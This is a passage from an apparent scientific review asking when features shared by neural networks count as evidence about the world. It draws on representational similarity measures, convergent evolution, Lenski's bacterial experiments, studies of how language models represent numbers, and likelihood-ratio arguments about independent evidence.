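Different methods of comparing models with the brain can even lead to opposite conclusions. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* collects several conflicting results. On Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for how brain-like a model is, better image classifiers scored higher, though the improvement levelled off. Other studies used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares which items two systems treat as alike. One found that neither larger models nor different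 architectures agreed significantly better with people's judgments of similarity. Another found that more complex models resembled human brain activity less. These studies also used different data, so the measure may not explain the whole disagreement. But Soni, Srivastava and colleagues make the general point in the title of their paper, *Conclusions drawn from neural network to brain alignment depend strongly on the chosen similarity measure* (2024, revised in 2026).

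Using several measures helps only if they are really different. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* explains that RSA and CKA are mathematically equivalent once RSA includes a step that centres the data, so their agreement is not a second confirmation. The article also warns against treating prediction as similarity, because a network's activity may predict a brain's well when the reverse is not true. Chen and Bonner's *Universal dimensions of visual representation* is a better example. It found that the link between brain activity and the dimensions that vision networks share held under two kinds of regression and under one-to-one matching of units, which is a much stricter test.

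One way to choose a measure is to ask how similar two animals of the same species are. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) looks for the kind of transformation that maps one animal's brain responses onto another's, then applies the same standard to models, which gives the measure an independent basis. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that two individuals may compute the same thing in ways that don't map onto each other. A model could then match a person's brain as well as another person's does and still lack something both people compute.

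Another criterion is that differences in behaviour should appear as differences in representation. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) treats this criterion as central and the question of which measures meet it as open. Kapoor's results suggest that it is hard to meet. Nearly all the alignment between the networks appeared during the first pass through the training data, long before they performed at their best, so the alignment scores changed little while behaviour kept improving.

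### Scores that are too high or too low

A similarity score can be high because two networks share a simple feature that outweighs everything else in their activity. In Lampinen's experiment with one simple and one complicated feature, even the units that carried information about the complicated feature usually responded more to the simple one. A network that computed both features therefore looked very similar to a network that computed only the simple feature, and very different from a network that computed only the complicated feature.

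A small calculation with CKA shows how large this effect can be. In its linear form,

CKA(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

where A and B hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input, one column per unit and each column centred on zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Give each network two units. In both networks, one unit carries the same simple feature with a variance of 10. The other carries a complicated feature with a variance of 1, but the two complicated features are unrelated to each other and to the simple one. The score is then 10² / (10² + 1²), or 0.99, although half of the features in each network have no counterpart in the other.

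Scores can also be too low. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, studied *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by mixing features within units. If a unit in one network carries a single feature and a unit in the other mixes n independent features equally, their correlation is at most 1/√n. The limit is 0.58 for three features and 0.45 for five. Li and colleagues counted a unit as unmatched if its best correlation was below 0.5, so their method could miss a feature that both networks had.

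Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress and reconstruct 64 features, using 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in a pair differed only in their random seeds. With 32 units, both networks represented nearly all the features, but hardly any unit mixed them in the same way as a unit in the other network. For each network, the researchers then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a further network that re-expresses the activations through a larger set of units. Few of these units are active at once, so each can ideally stand for one feature. Comparing these units instead of the original ones raised the matching scores sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units, but lowered them for the networks with 8 units, which had fewer features in common.

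The scores also rose in the deep layers of two image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. This may help explain why Li and colleagues found so few matches in deeper layers. But the autoencoder's settings, such as how many units it has and how many may be active, also affect what counts as one feature.

### Convergence by chance

Some similarity would occur even if nothing pushed lineages towards it. In *Is convergence surprising?*, Stayton simulated traits changing by small random steps, without selection. With enough species, some came to resemble distant relatives.

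The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of species. Ten species make 45 pairs, but a thousand species make 499,500. If each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accidental match, we would expect almost no matches among the ten species and about 50 among the thousand. A biologist who published only those 50 would have an impressive list, even though every match on it was accidental.

Stayton therefore wants researchers to use a null model, an estimate of how much convergence would occur without the cause they propose. He also recommends defining convergence by its pattern alone. If the definition includes adaptation, each new example will seem to confirm that adaptation caused the convergence.

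Stayton, in *The Definition, Recognition, and Interpretation of Convergent Evolution, and Two New Measures*, offers two measures that assume no cause. One counts how many lineages entered a particular region of trait space. The other gives the share of the distance between two lineages that later evolution closed:

C = 1 − D_now / D_max

If two lineages were once 10 units apart and are now 2 apart, C, the share of the distance they have closed, is 0.8. For networks, this measure could give a different answer from a similarity score. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, for example, the trained language models still resembled one another but were less alike than untrained ones, so they had closed none of the distance between the untrained and trained states.

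Searching for the best match raises similarity by chance in networks too. Suppose we compare one unit with 1,000 unrelated units, using 100 test images. A typical chance correlation is about 0.1, positive or negative, but the highest of the 1,000 will be around 0.3. With 10,000 images, the highest would be around 0.03. Researchers can estimate the effect by shuffling the images and repeating the whole search, as Gröger and colleagues did for entire layers.

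### Hits without misses

In a 2018 lecture, Losos repeated his objection to lists and asked biologists to stop making them. McConwell recounts that the audience then spent the question period proposing cases of convergence.

Speed and Arbuckle suggest reporting rates instead, because larger groups of species have more opportunities for convergence and older groups have had more time for it. Biologists could divide the number of convergent events by the number of species or by millions of years, or report it as a share of the largest number possible. They should also measure how strong the convergence is. Speed and Arbuckle's index rises as the species being tested become more similar to one another and more different from the rest, and it gives more weight to similarity between distant relatives. The index can be misleading without the family tree, because a group that kept an ancestral trait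 while its relatives changed can score as highly as one that converged.

Their index also cannot handle a trait that the other species lack completely, such as the camera eye. In that case, they suggest looking only at animals with camera eyes and checking which components those eyes share. Researchers could usefully do something similar with curve detectors found in several networks, checking whether they have the same inputs, weights and effects on later layers.

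A study of networks could report a rate as well. Researchers would choose F features in one network by a rule fixed in advance, look for each of them in N other networks, and count the number of matches, M:

r = M / (F × N)

Researchers would repeat the search on shuffled data to get a chance rate r₀, and correct the observed match rate r by reporting (r − r₀) / (1 − r₀). For example, 200 features and 10 other networks give 2,000 opportunities for a match. If 900 of these produce a match, r is 0.45, and with a chance rate of 0.05 the corrected figure is 0.42. They would also have to state the similarity measure, the threshold for a match and the test inputs, since changing any of these can change the number of matches, M.

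A single rate could still hide the influence of related networks. All 900 matches might come from five networks with the same architecture as the first. The rate would then be 0.9 for those five and zero for the others, so the overall rate of 0.45 would not describe either group. The study should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of comparison in the table above. Speed and Arbuckle make a similar recommendation for biology, where they consider convergence most impressive when it persists across many different environments.

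Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in four architectures but not how many other features they had looked for without success. In 2015, Li and colleagues reported the share of units in each layer that had no match, which is closer to a success rate. But their four networks differed only in their random seeds, so even a perfect match rate would have been little evidence about other architectures.

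## Experiments that separate surroundings, construction and chance

To find out why different networks share features, researchers need to vary the data and the design one at a time. Biologists have run experiments of this kind with bacteria, which go through thousands of generations in a few years and can be frozen and revived later.

### Adaptation, history and chance

In 1995 Michael Travisano and colleagues took one bacterium from each of Lenski's twelve *E. coli* populations, which had by then spent 2,000 generations living on glucose. They founded three new populations from each bacterium and kept all 36 for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. With this design, they could split any trait into parts. For population j from founder i,

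y_ij = μ + h_i + c_ij

Here μ is the average over all the populations, h_i is how far the average of founder i's three populations lies from μ, and c_ij is how far one population lies from the average of its own group. The change in μ over the 1,000 generations measures adaptation, the change that the populations shared. The variance of h measures history, because the founders differed only in what had happened to their ancestors. The variance of c measures chance, because the three populations in a group began identical and lived in the same conditions.

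For example, suppose one founder's cells have a volume of 1.0 and another's 1.4. The first founder's populations end at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and the second's at 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. The overall average has risen from 1.2 to 1.4, which is the shared response. The two groups' averages still differ by 0.4, as their founders did, so all of the historical difference remains. The differences within each group come from chance.

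The founders varied a great deal in how well they grew on maltose, but their descendants ended up with nearly the same fitness. History and chance affected cell size much more than fitness. Selection acts directly on fitness, so it tends to reduce differences in fitness. Cell size was only weakly related to fitness, and populations could do equally well with cells of different sizes. According to The LTEE, the website of Lenski's experiment, the similar fitness of the original twelve populations is perhaps not too surprising, because fitness combines the effects of all the underlying changes.

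A network's loss is the closest counterpart to fitness, and a feature is more like cell size. Li's networks had almost equal accuracy, although many of their units did not match. But evolution can also erase the effects of history on traits other than fitness. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* describes fruit flies from three latitudes that reached the same body size, fecundity and resistance to starvation after only 22 generations in a laboratory.

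Travisano's design does not fully separate surroundings from construction. Every founder was *E. coli* and every new population lived on maltose, so a change they all made might be due to either. The historical differences were also fairly shallow, since they came from chance mutations over 2,000 generations. The closest equivalent for neural networks would be to train several separately on one data set and then continue training them all on another. The difference between two architectures is more like the difference between two species. Smith, Smith and colleagues, in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, report that deep and shallow history both affected fitness, but only shallow history produced predictable patterns.

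### Replaying the citrate population

All twelve of Lenski's populations always had citrate in their flasks, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and only one population evolved the ability to do so. That may have taken a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any population, or it may have depended on earlier mutations that only this population happened to have.

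*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018), a review of such experiments, describes how Blount and other colleagues tested these explanations in 2008. Lenski's group had frozen samples of every population every 500 generations. The researchers revived bacteria from 16 points in this population's past and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The ability reappeared only in populations that started from generation 20,000 or later. If one rare mutation had been enough, the ability should have been about equally likely to appear from any starting point. Lenski concluded that the change relied on a chain of earlier genetic events, according to The Scientist's *Evolution loves history*.

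*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) found that the ability to use citrate would have been slightly useful even to the original ancestor. But any early citrate users would have had to compete with bacteria that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. This adaptation to glucose then made the ability harmful. Later mutations, some of which seem to have helped the bacteria feed on acetate, made it slightly useful again. By then competition had eased, and the citrate users survived long enough to improve.

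Another research group, however, obtained more citrate-using *E. coli* through prolonged and intense selection for that ability. How much an outcome depends on chance therefore depends partly on the environment, because the same ability can be a rare accident in one environment and easier to obtain in another.

A replay of a different Lenski population shows an effect of construction. Early samples contained two competing lineages, and the one that eventually took over was less fit at first. When researchers restarted evolution from these samples, that lineage was more likely than the other to gain mutations with large benefits. An interaction between mutations at two places in the genome explained the difference.

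### How repeatable the experiments are

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. They chose the studies for variety, so the survey can't give an overall rate of repetition. In most experiments, populations that started out identical changed in broadly similar ways, but they differed least in fitness, more in traits and most in genes. Populations with equal fitness in one environment often had unequal fitness in another. The mutations they had accumulated had little effect on fitness where they arose, but affected it when conditions changed.

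How repeatable genetic changes look also depends on whether researchers compare individual mutations or the molecular pathways they affect. In one experiment, 115 populations of *E. coli* adapted to a temperature of 42.2°C over 2,000 generations. Researchers sequenced one bacterium from each population and found more than 1,000 mutations, but most seemed to affect just two pathways. Repetition and contingency can also occur together. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports both extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency.

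Selection often overcame differences between founders, but less reliably when the founders had been apart for longer or had evolved in more different environments. Ord and Summers, and later Blount and colleagues, found a similar trend in nature. These small replays of evolution support Gould's view that history matters, but they show more repetition than he led people to expect.

### Two ways to find a number pattern

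Fu and colleagues separately varied the data, the architecture and the training method in experiments on how language models represent numbers. The tokenizer they used gives each whole number n from 0 to 999 its own token, so each has its own embedding e(n), a list of coordinates. They looked for repeating patterns in these embeddings in two ways.

One measure is the Fourier power at a chosen frequency ν. To calculate it, they multiply the embeddings by a wave and add them up:

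F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) e^(−2πiνn)

where N is 1,000. The power is the squared length of F(ν). If it is much higher at ν = 1/10 than at nearby frequencies, the embeddings have a spike at period 10, which means that some part of them tends to repeat every ten numbers.

The other measure is whether a simple classifier, called a linear probe, can read a number's remainder from its embedding. For division by 10, the remainder is the number's last digit. The probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates for each possible remainder and picks the highest. Fu and colleagues report its success as Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

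κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Here T is the divisor. A κ of 0% means the probe does no better than guessing, and 100% means it is always right. For last digits, a κ of 85.4% corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined that was trained on ordinary text. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, several models of other designs, and older methods that only learn word embeddings. The spikes also appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. But a linear probe could read remainders from only some of the trained models.

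### Why a spike is not enough

The two measures come apart because a spike reflects only averages. Let μ_r be the average embedding of all numbers with remainder r, and μ the average of all the embeddings. If Φ_T is the total power at period T and its harmonics (the faster waves that also fit exactly into T numbers), then

Φ_T / N = (1/T) Σ |μ_r − μ|²

So Φ_T measures how far apart the groups' averages are, but not how widely the numbers within each group are scattered.

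If Φ_T is zero, all the groups have the same average. When logistic regression, the kind of probe Fu and colleagues used, is fitted to groups of equal size with equal averages, its best weights are zero, so it can't beat guessing. Their probe therefore needs some power at period T to work. Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can beat guessing when Φ_T is zero, which is slightly too strong. For example, if the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 are at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 are at 1, 1 and −2, both groups average zero, but a cut at zero sorts four of the six numbers correctly.

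Their proof that it is not sufficient uses embeddings with a single coordinate:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

Suppose A is 5 and B is 0.03. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 then lie at 35, 35.03 and 35.06. All numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so a probe can easily tell them apart. If B is 31 instead, 7, 17 and 27 lie at 35, 66 and 97. The nearest neighbour of 7 is now 11, at 36, and the probe does barely better than guessing. But the averages for successive digits are still 5 apart, so Φ₁₀ has not changed.

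Real embeddings have many coordinates, so a probe can look for a direction in which the groups' averages are far apart and the scatter within each group is small. The best such ratio is

λ = max over v of (vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v)

where v is a direction, S_B describes the spread between the groups' averages and S_W the scatter within the groups. Fu and colleagues compared a transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. The LSTM had more power at period 10, but its λ was about a hundred times smaller. Its last digits were there on average but lost in the scatter.

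### Changing the text or the network

For the controlled experiments, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Besides the transformer and the LSTM, they used Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two newer designs that also carry a running memory. They trained each model with either the Muon or the AdamW optimizer. The table gives κ for last digits and groups the changes by whether they affected the network's surroundings or its construction.

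| Factor changed | Model and conditions | κ for last digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Transformer, Muon, original text | 85.4 |
| Surroundings | At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Surroundings | Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Surroundings | No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Surroundings | Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Surroundings | Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
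| Surroundings | Every number redrawn at random | Near 0 |
| Construction | Gated DeltaNet, Muon | 77.8 |
| Construction | Mamba-2, Muon | 76.7 |
| Construction | Transformer, AdamW | 72.1 |
| Construction | Gated DeltaNet, AdamW | 69.7 |
| Construction | Mamba-2, AdamW | 80.1 |
| Construction | LSTM, AdamW | Near 0 |
| Construction | LSTM with residual connections | 39 |

The spikes remained after every change to the text. Even when Fu and colleagues replaced each number with a random draw, keeping only how often each number occurs overall, the spectrum looked almost the same. The spikes can therefore be attributed to surroundings, specifically to a very simple property of the text. Researchers who looked only for spikes would have found nearly universal convergence and learned little about what the models do with numbers.

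The text must provide more information for last digits to be readable. When Fu and colleagues swapped numbers between texts, they kept realistic sequences of numbers but broke the link between each number and the words around it, and κ fell from 85.4 to 28.8. When they kept the words but prevented numbers from interacting, κ fell to 45.0. The model evidently learns from both the words near a number and the other numbers nearby. These effects overlap, since a shorter window also contains fewer numbers, so we can't add them up to find how much each contributes.

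The same transformer also learned long addition faster after training on the original text than after training on text with random numbers. This suggests that readable digits are useful but doesn't prove it, because randomizing the numbers also removed everything else the text could teach about them.

The LSTM learned from the same text as the others, so its failure counts as an effect of construction. Using four layers instead of twelve made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can skip the layer, raised κ to 39 for last digits and 85 for odd and even. This is good evidence that residual connections matter, but not that they account for the whole difference. The original LSTM also had no normalization and only about half as many non-embedding parameters as the transformer.

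The optimizer is also part of a network's construction, but its effect depended on the architecture. Muon did better than AdamW for the transformer and Gated DeltaNet and slightly worse for Mamba-2. The Mamba-2 difference is only 3.4 points, so further training runs might reverse it.

### When the seed decides

Chance had a larger effect when Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, both optimizers produced the same spikes, and probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. With numbers of up to three digits, results varied with the optimizer and random seed, and probe accuracy stayed close to random guessing. One AdamW run suddenly learned to add unseen pairs, while another with a different seed never did.

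The tokenizer explains why the longer sums were more constrained. It cuts long numbers into blocks of three digits, so the model has to add each pair of blocks and carry anything over to the next. Each block of the answer is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

For example, 700 + 600 gives a block of 300 and a carry of 1. The model therefore has to treat the numbers 0 to 999 as a circle, where 0 follows 999. The three-digit task included only sums up to 999, so the answer never wrapped round, and many different representations would work equally well.

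In a further test with six-digit numbers, a tokenizer with three-digit blocks produced the usual features, but one that gave most whole numbers a single token did not. The tokenizer is again hard to classify, because changing it also changes the problem the network has to solve.

The seed mattered most where the task and the network's construction allowed several solutions, as with the perpendicular directions in a linear model. Two seeds per optimizer are enough to show that the outcome can vary, but too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs. To learn more, researchers could copy the citrate experiment by saving the successful AdamW run at regular intervals and restarting it many times from each point, with the training examples in a different order each time. If almost every restart succeeded, even from the beginning, the starting weights probably decided the outcome. If almost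 all restarts succeeded only from later points, something during training must have made success more likely.

### Numbers in other bases

Periods of 2, 5 and 10 look like a product of counting in tens. To check, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in other bases. In base 15, the probes perfectly recovered remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead. The base is part of a model's surroundings, and specifically a human convention, because the quantities are the same whichever base people use to write them.

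In base 16, the probes found nothing and the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. Knowing a number's remainder modulo 10 is equivalent to knowing its remainders modulo 2 and modulo 5, so a network can add modulo 10 by solving two smaller, independent problems. It can similarly split 15 into 3 and 5. But the factors of 16 greater than 1 all share a factor of 2, so the problem doesn't split in this way.

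This is probably only part of the explanation. Even in base 16, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether the two numbers are. Remainders after division by 2 could therefore still have been useful to a network, and the theorem does not explain why they apparently weren't. Repeating the experiment with more seeds and architectures would show whether base 16 always has this effect.

The probes could not read remainders for 3, 7 or 9, which have no connection to base ten, in the 300-million-parameter models or GPT-2. But in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, κ was 98.8 for 3, 84.4 for 7 and 92.0 for 9. The largest model therefore represents more about numbers than their written form would suggest. These models differ in size, training text and design, so we can't tell which of these explains the result.

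### Earlier comparisons of vision networks

Studies of vision had already tried to separate the same factors. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*, Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared how well different networks predict human brain activity, while holding other factors as constant as they could. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted it about equally well, and so did networks with quite different training objectives. The training images made the largest and most consistent difference.

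Like the later experiment by Raugel and colleagues, this study points to surroundings. But it measures how well networks predict brain activity, not whether they share features, and networks with different features can predict a brain equally well. Bosch and colleagues cite the study among several in which very different models match brain data about equally well, and note that this happens especially when the comparison method is flexible. A flexible method could hide an effect of architecture. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* summarizes earlier work as showing that training data and objective often matter more than architecture for alignment with brains and behaviour, but it says that which factors make representations universal across models is still an open question.

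Architecture can matter more when researchers look at particular features. In *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks, vision transformers and a third kind of network from scratch on biological images. They found that architecture influenced whether the networks learned small-scale or large-scale features.

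The main earlier result on chance comes from Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*. They changed only the random starting weights and found substantial differences in the middle and later layers, although the networks classified images about equally well. They traced the differences to how the networks arrange individual examples of a category. A network has to separate cats from dogs to label pictures correctly, but it has some freedom in where it places each cat relative to the dogs.

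Other results suggest that these differences depend on the layer and the task. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports that in AlexNet, agreement between seeds was still above 0.95 in the third layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Visual perception of liquids* describes 100 copies of a network with different starting weights and different orders of training examples. All reproduced human judgments of liquids about equally well and had very similar activity, with first-layer similarity only slightly below 1. The task may have fewer solutions than object classification does. The high similarity may also be partly due to the measure, CKA, which a few strong shared features can dominate.

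Differences between seeds are also a useful baseline. If two architectures differ no more than two runs of the same architecture do, there is no need to explain the difference by construction. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* therefore began with 20 networks that differed only in their starting weights, where the researchers expected some shared dimensions.

### Varying world and architecture together

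Fu and colleagues changed the text for only one combination of architecture and optimizer, the transformer with Muon, and compared architectures only on the original text. We therefore don't know whether swapping the numbers would harm Gated DeltaNet as much, or whether an LSTM could learn readable remainders from a different kind of text. To find out, researchers would have to use a crossed design, training every architecture on every kind of data with several seeds for each combination.

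A hypothetical experiment shows why both factors have to vary at once. Suppose researchers train transformers and LSTMs on ordinary text and on the same text with every number rewritten in base 15. They then measure κ for remainders when dividing by 10:

| | Ordinary text | Numbers in base 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 80 | 0 |
| LSTM | 0 | 0 |

A laboratory that used only ordinary text would attribute the whole 80 points to architecture. Another that trained only transformers would attribute the same 80 points to the text. Both would have measured correctly, but the feature needs the right text and the right architecture together, so neither factor has a share of its own. With the full design, the score for world w, architecture a and seed s splits into

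y_was = μ + W_w + A_a + I_wa + c_was

where W is the average effect of the world, A is that of the architecture, I is the part that depends on the particular combination, and c is the variation between seeds. This extends the equation for the bacteria, whose surroundings did not vary.

If few solutions work well in a given world, different architectures should develop the same features there, and W would be large. If construction determines the features, an architecture should develop the same ones in different worlds, and A would be large. A large c would mean that neither the world nor the architecture determines the features. Bosch and colleagues would probably expect I to matter too, since they think representations depend on how several constraints combine. Researchers can also test these predictions with similarity scores, by comparing pairs of networks that share only a world, only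 an architecture, both or neither.

The worlds have to differ in ways that researchers understand. Two collections of photographs may share the photographers' habits, and even satellite images record the same planet. Artificial worlds would be more informative, because researchers can choose which regularities they contain. For example, they could invent a calendar with ten months and check whether networks trained on texts that use it represent the months as ten points on a circle. But artificial worlds may be much simpler than the real one, so the experiment would also need natural data that is less tied to human perception. Bosch and colleagues suggest smell and echolocation. They would also test architectures beyond convolutional networks and transformers, including networks with feedback connections and networks that avoid copying the same weights across an image, which the brain cannot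 do.

The comparison also has to be fair to each network. Engineers have spent years finding good settings for transformers on ordinary text, and a less familiar design could fail because of a badly chosen learning rate. Researchers should tune every combination separately and compare networks at a similar level of performance as well as at the end of training. They should also test every network on inputs from all the worlds. Otherwise a network could score low because the test inputs were unfamiliar to it, as may have happened in Raugel's experiment.

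Training every combination of four worlds, four architectures and five seeds would take 80 runs, which is feasible for small networks but expensive for large language models. If money is short, it would usually be better to cut seeds than worlds, as long as each combination keeps at least two or three seeds. More seeds give a better estimate of the effect of chance, but they don't increase the number of worlds being compared.

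## Whether convergence under a shared architecture is evidence about the world

For most features that networks share, nobody has varied both the data and the architecture. Researchers usually have several networks of similar design that agree, and they want to know whether the agreement is evidence about the world. A sceptic can answer that it isn't, because if the architecture would have produced the feature in any world, finding it repeatedly gives us no information about ours.

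The argument against treating convergence as evidence about the world is valid, but it needs a stronger premise than that the networks share an architecture. Cameras of the same model share a design, yet their pictures still depend on what is in front of them. Convergence is evidence about the world to the extent that the features the networks learn depend on the world, and we can express this dependence with probabilities.

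### The argument in numbers

Let H be the hypothesis that the world has some structure, and E the observation that a network has learned the matching feature. The *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the observation is with and without the structure:

LR = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Multiplying the odds on H before the observation by this ratio gives the odds afterwards, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

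As an invented example, suppose each architecture learns the feature with probability 0.95 if the world has the structure and 0.5 if it doesn't. Finding the feature in one network then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9. If we began with even odds, we should now be about 66% confident that the structure exists.

Five unrelated architectures that all learn the feature are much stronger evidence. If their results are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, and 1.9⁵ is about 25. Even odds then become about 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

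Suppose five runs share an architecture that determines whether they all learn the feature or none does, but we don't know beforehand which will happen. The probability that all five learn it is 0.95 if the structure exists and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1.9, the same as for one run. More runs wouldn't change the ratio, because each would have to match the first.

In the sceptic's case, the architecture produces the feature whatever the world is like, so both probabilities are 1 and their ratio is 1. Similarly, the weights of the linear model trained on one example would have ended in the proportion 1 to 2 for any nonzero target. But their size did depend on the target, so the same weights could be evidence about one fact and not about another.

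Networks that lack the feature are also evidence. With these figures, an architecture that fails to learn it gives a ratio of 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1. Four successes and one failure give a combined ratio of 1.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 1.3. A researcher who reported only the four successes would claim a ratio of about 13.

### When the ratios multiply

Multiplying is legitimate only under a condition that Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call conditional probabilistic independence. For two networks, each observation must support H by itself, and

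P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

The same equation must hold with "not H" in place of H. Once we know whether the structure exists, learning that one network has the feature must not change how likely we think the other is to have it.

Different methods can agree on a false result if they share a step. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with electron and light microscopes, in samples preserved in several ways, and others purified it from several species to find out what it did. Most scientists later concluded that mesosomes were artefacts. According to Stegenga and Menon, the apparently different observations had relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples.

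If several pieces of evidence depend on the same step, that doesn't show their conclusion is false. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that turns harmless pneumonia bacteria into dangerous ones. Critics objected that all six depended on the same method of purification, and that the chemical tests of the time could have missed up to 5% protein in the extract. This was a reasonable objection, but biologists now accept that Avery was right. Similarly, a shared architecture is a reason to give less weight to networks' agreement on a feature, but it doesn't show that the feature is an artefact.

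It is also not enough for the sources of evidence to have nothing in common. In an example from Stegenga and Menon, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, in California, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% and 40% of the others. Each clue alone points to La Jolla with a ratio of 1.5. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together point away from La Jolla, with a ratio of 0.5. The hair test and the blood test share no equipment or assumptions that matter, but multiplying their ratios would still mislead a detective.

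Networks with unrelated architectures can fail the condition in a more ordinary way, by learning from the same data. Suppose that, if the structure doesn't exist, there is a 20% chance that a quirk of the training data imitates it, and that each architecture then learns the feature with probability 0.95. Without the quirk, suppose each learns it with probability of about 0.39, which keeps the overall probability at 0.5. One architecture that learns the feature still gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9, but five give only 4.8. The ratio can't exceed 5 however many architectures agree, because the quirk would produce agreement just as well as the real structure would.

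| Five networks that all have the feature | Probability if the structure exists | Probability if it doesn't | Ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated architectures, independent results | 0.774 | 0.031 | 25 | 96% |
| Unrelated architectures, possible quirk in shared data | 0.774 | 0.162 | 4.8 | 83% |
| One architecture that decides for all five | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 66% |
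| One architecture that always yields the feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Researchers seldom know which row describes their case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an architecture always yields the feature, and that otherwise its runs are independent, each finding the feature with probability 0.95 if the structure is real and 0.5 if it isn't. One run that finds the feature then gives a likelihood ratio of 1.7, and seven give 6.8. After that the ratio falls, to 4.2 for twenty runs and 1.05 for a hundred. Independent runs would miss even a real structure about one time in twenty, so a hundred successes in a hundred runs suggests that the architecture yields the feature whether or not the structure is real. Five failures would have ruled that out, and the other ninety-five runs would then have been overwhelming evidence for the structure. Real runs share their data and are never this independent,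 but the example shows why perfect agreement between runs of one architecture is weak evidence about the world.

Stegenga and Menon think scientists often won't be able to tell whether the condition holds. They also point out that a shared assumption is harmless if it is almost certainly right. Nearly all networks run on chips that do the same arithmetic, and nobody worries that the arithmetic creates edge detectors. A shared nonlinearity is a more serious concern, because it affects which solutions a network learns easily.

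### Testing one architecture in different worlds

A shared architecture can also improve the evidence. *The Role of Analogy in Adaptive Explanation* recommends comparing closely related lineages because this controls for differences in development. For the same reason, the inferences from one lineage to another that Currie studies are easier to defend when the two lineages are built alike, provided that the environments vary.

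Researchers can train one network architecture on data that lack the structure and count how often the feature appears anyway, an experiment biologists cannot run for the Cambrian. The resulting frequency is a direct estimate of P(E | not H), the probability on which the sceptic's argument depends.

Ingrosso and Goldt's comparison of sharp and blurry images comes close to testing the sceptic's premise that networks with a shared architecture would learn the same features whatever their data depicted. Local filters appeared only with the sharp images, so the premise is false for those filters in those networks. It is more plausible for the waves that Marchetti and colleagues obtained from random signals. Those waves are evidence only of how the researchers had shifted or rotated the signals, not of anything the signals depicted.

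If tests showed that an architecture learned a feature in 95% of runs with the structure and 5% of runs without it, the likelihood ratio would be 19. A single network that learned the feature would then be nearly as strong evidence of the structure as five unrelated architectures in the earlier calculation. Similarly, we trust a thermometer because someone has checked its design at known temperatures, which is more useful than agreement among a thousand unchecked copies.

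The estimate covers only the alternatives that researchers have tried. An architecture that learns no local filters from blurry images might learn them from images with some other property, such as the faint square blocks that compression leaves in digital photographs. Its filters would then detect edges created by the file format rather than by the scene.

### Architecture as second-hand evidence

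Even if an architecture would produce a feature in any world, the architecture may contain information about ours, because researchers tried many designs and kept those that worked on real data.

This reply has a precedent in *evolutionary epistemology*, which treats knowledge as a product of selection. In 1941 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz argued that the basic forms of human thought, which Kant held to be prior to all experience, are prior only to the individual's experience. In his view, the species acquired them because they suited our ancestors' environments, much as a fish's fin suits the water before the fish hatches. The psychologist Donald Campbell later described both inherited dispositions and scientific theories as products of blind variation and selective retention. An expectation that an animal has at birth can be evidence about the places where its ancestors lived, even though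 the animal has not learned anything yet.

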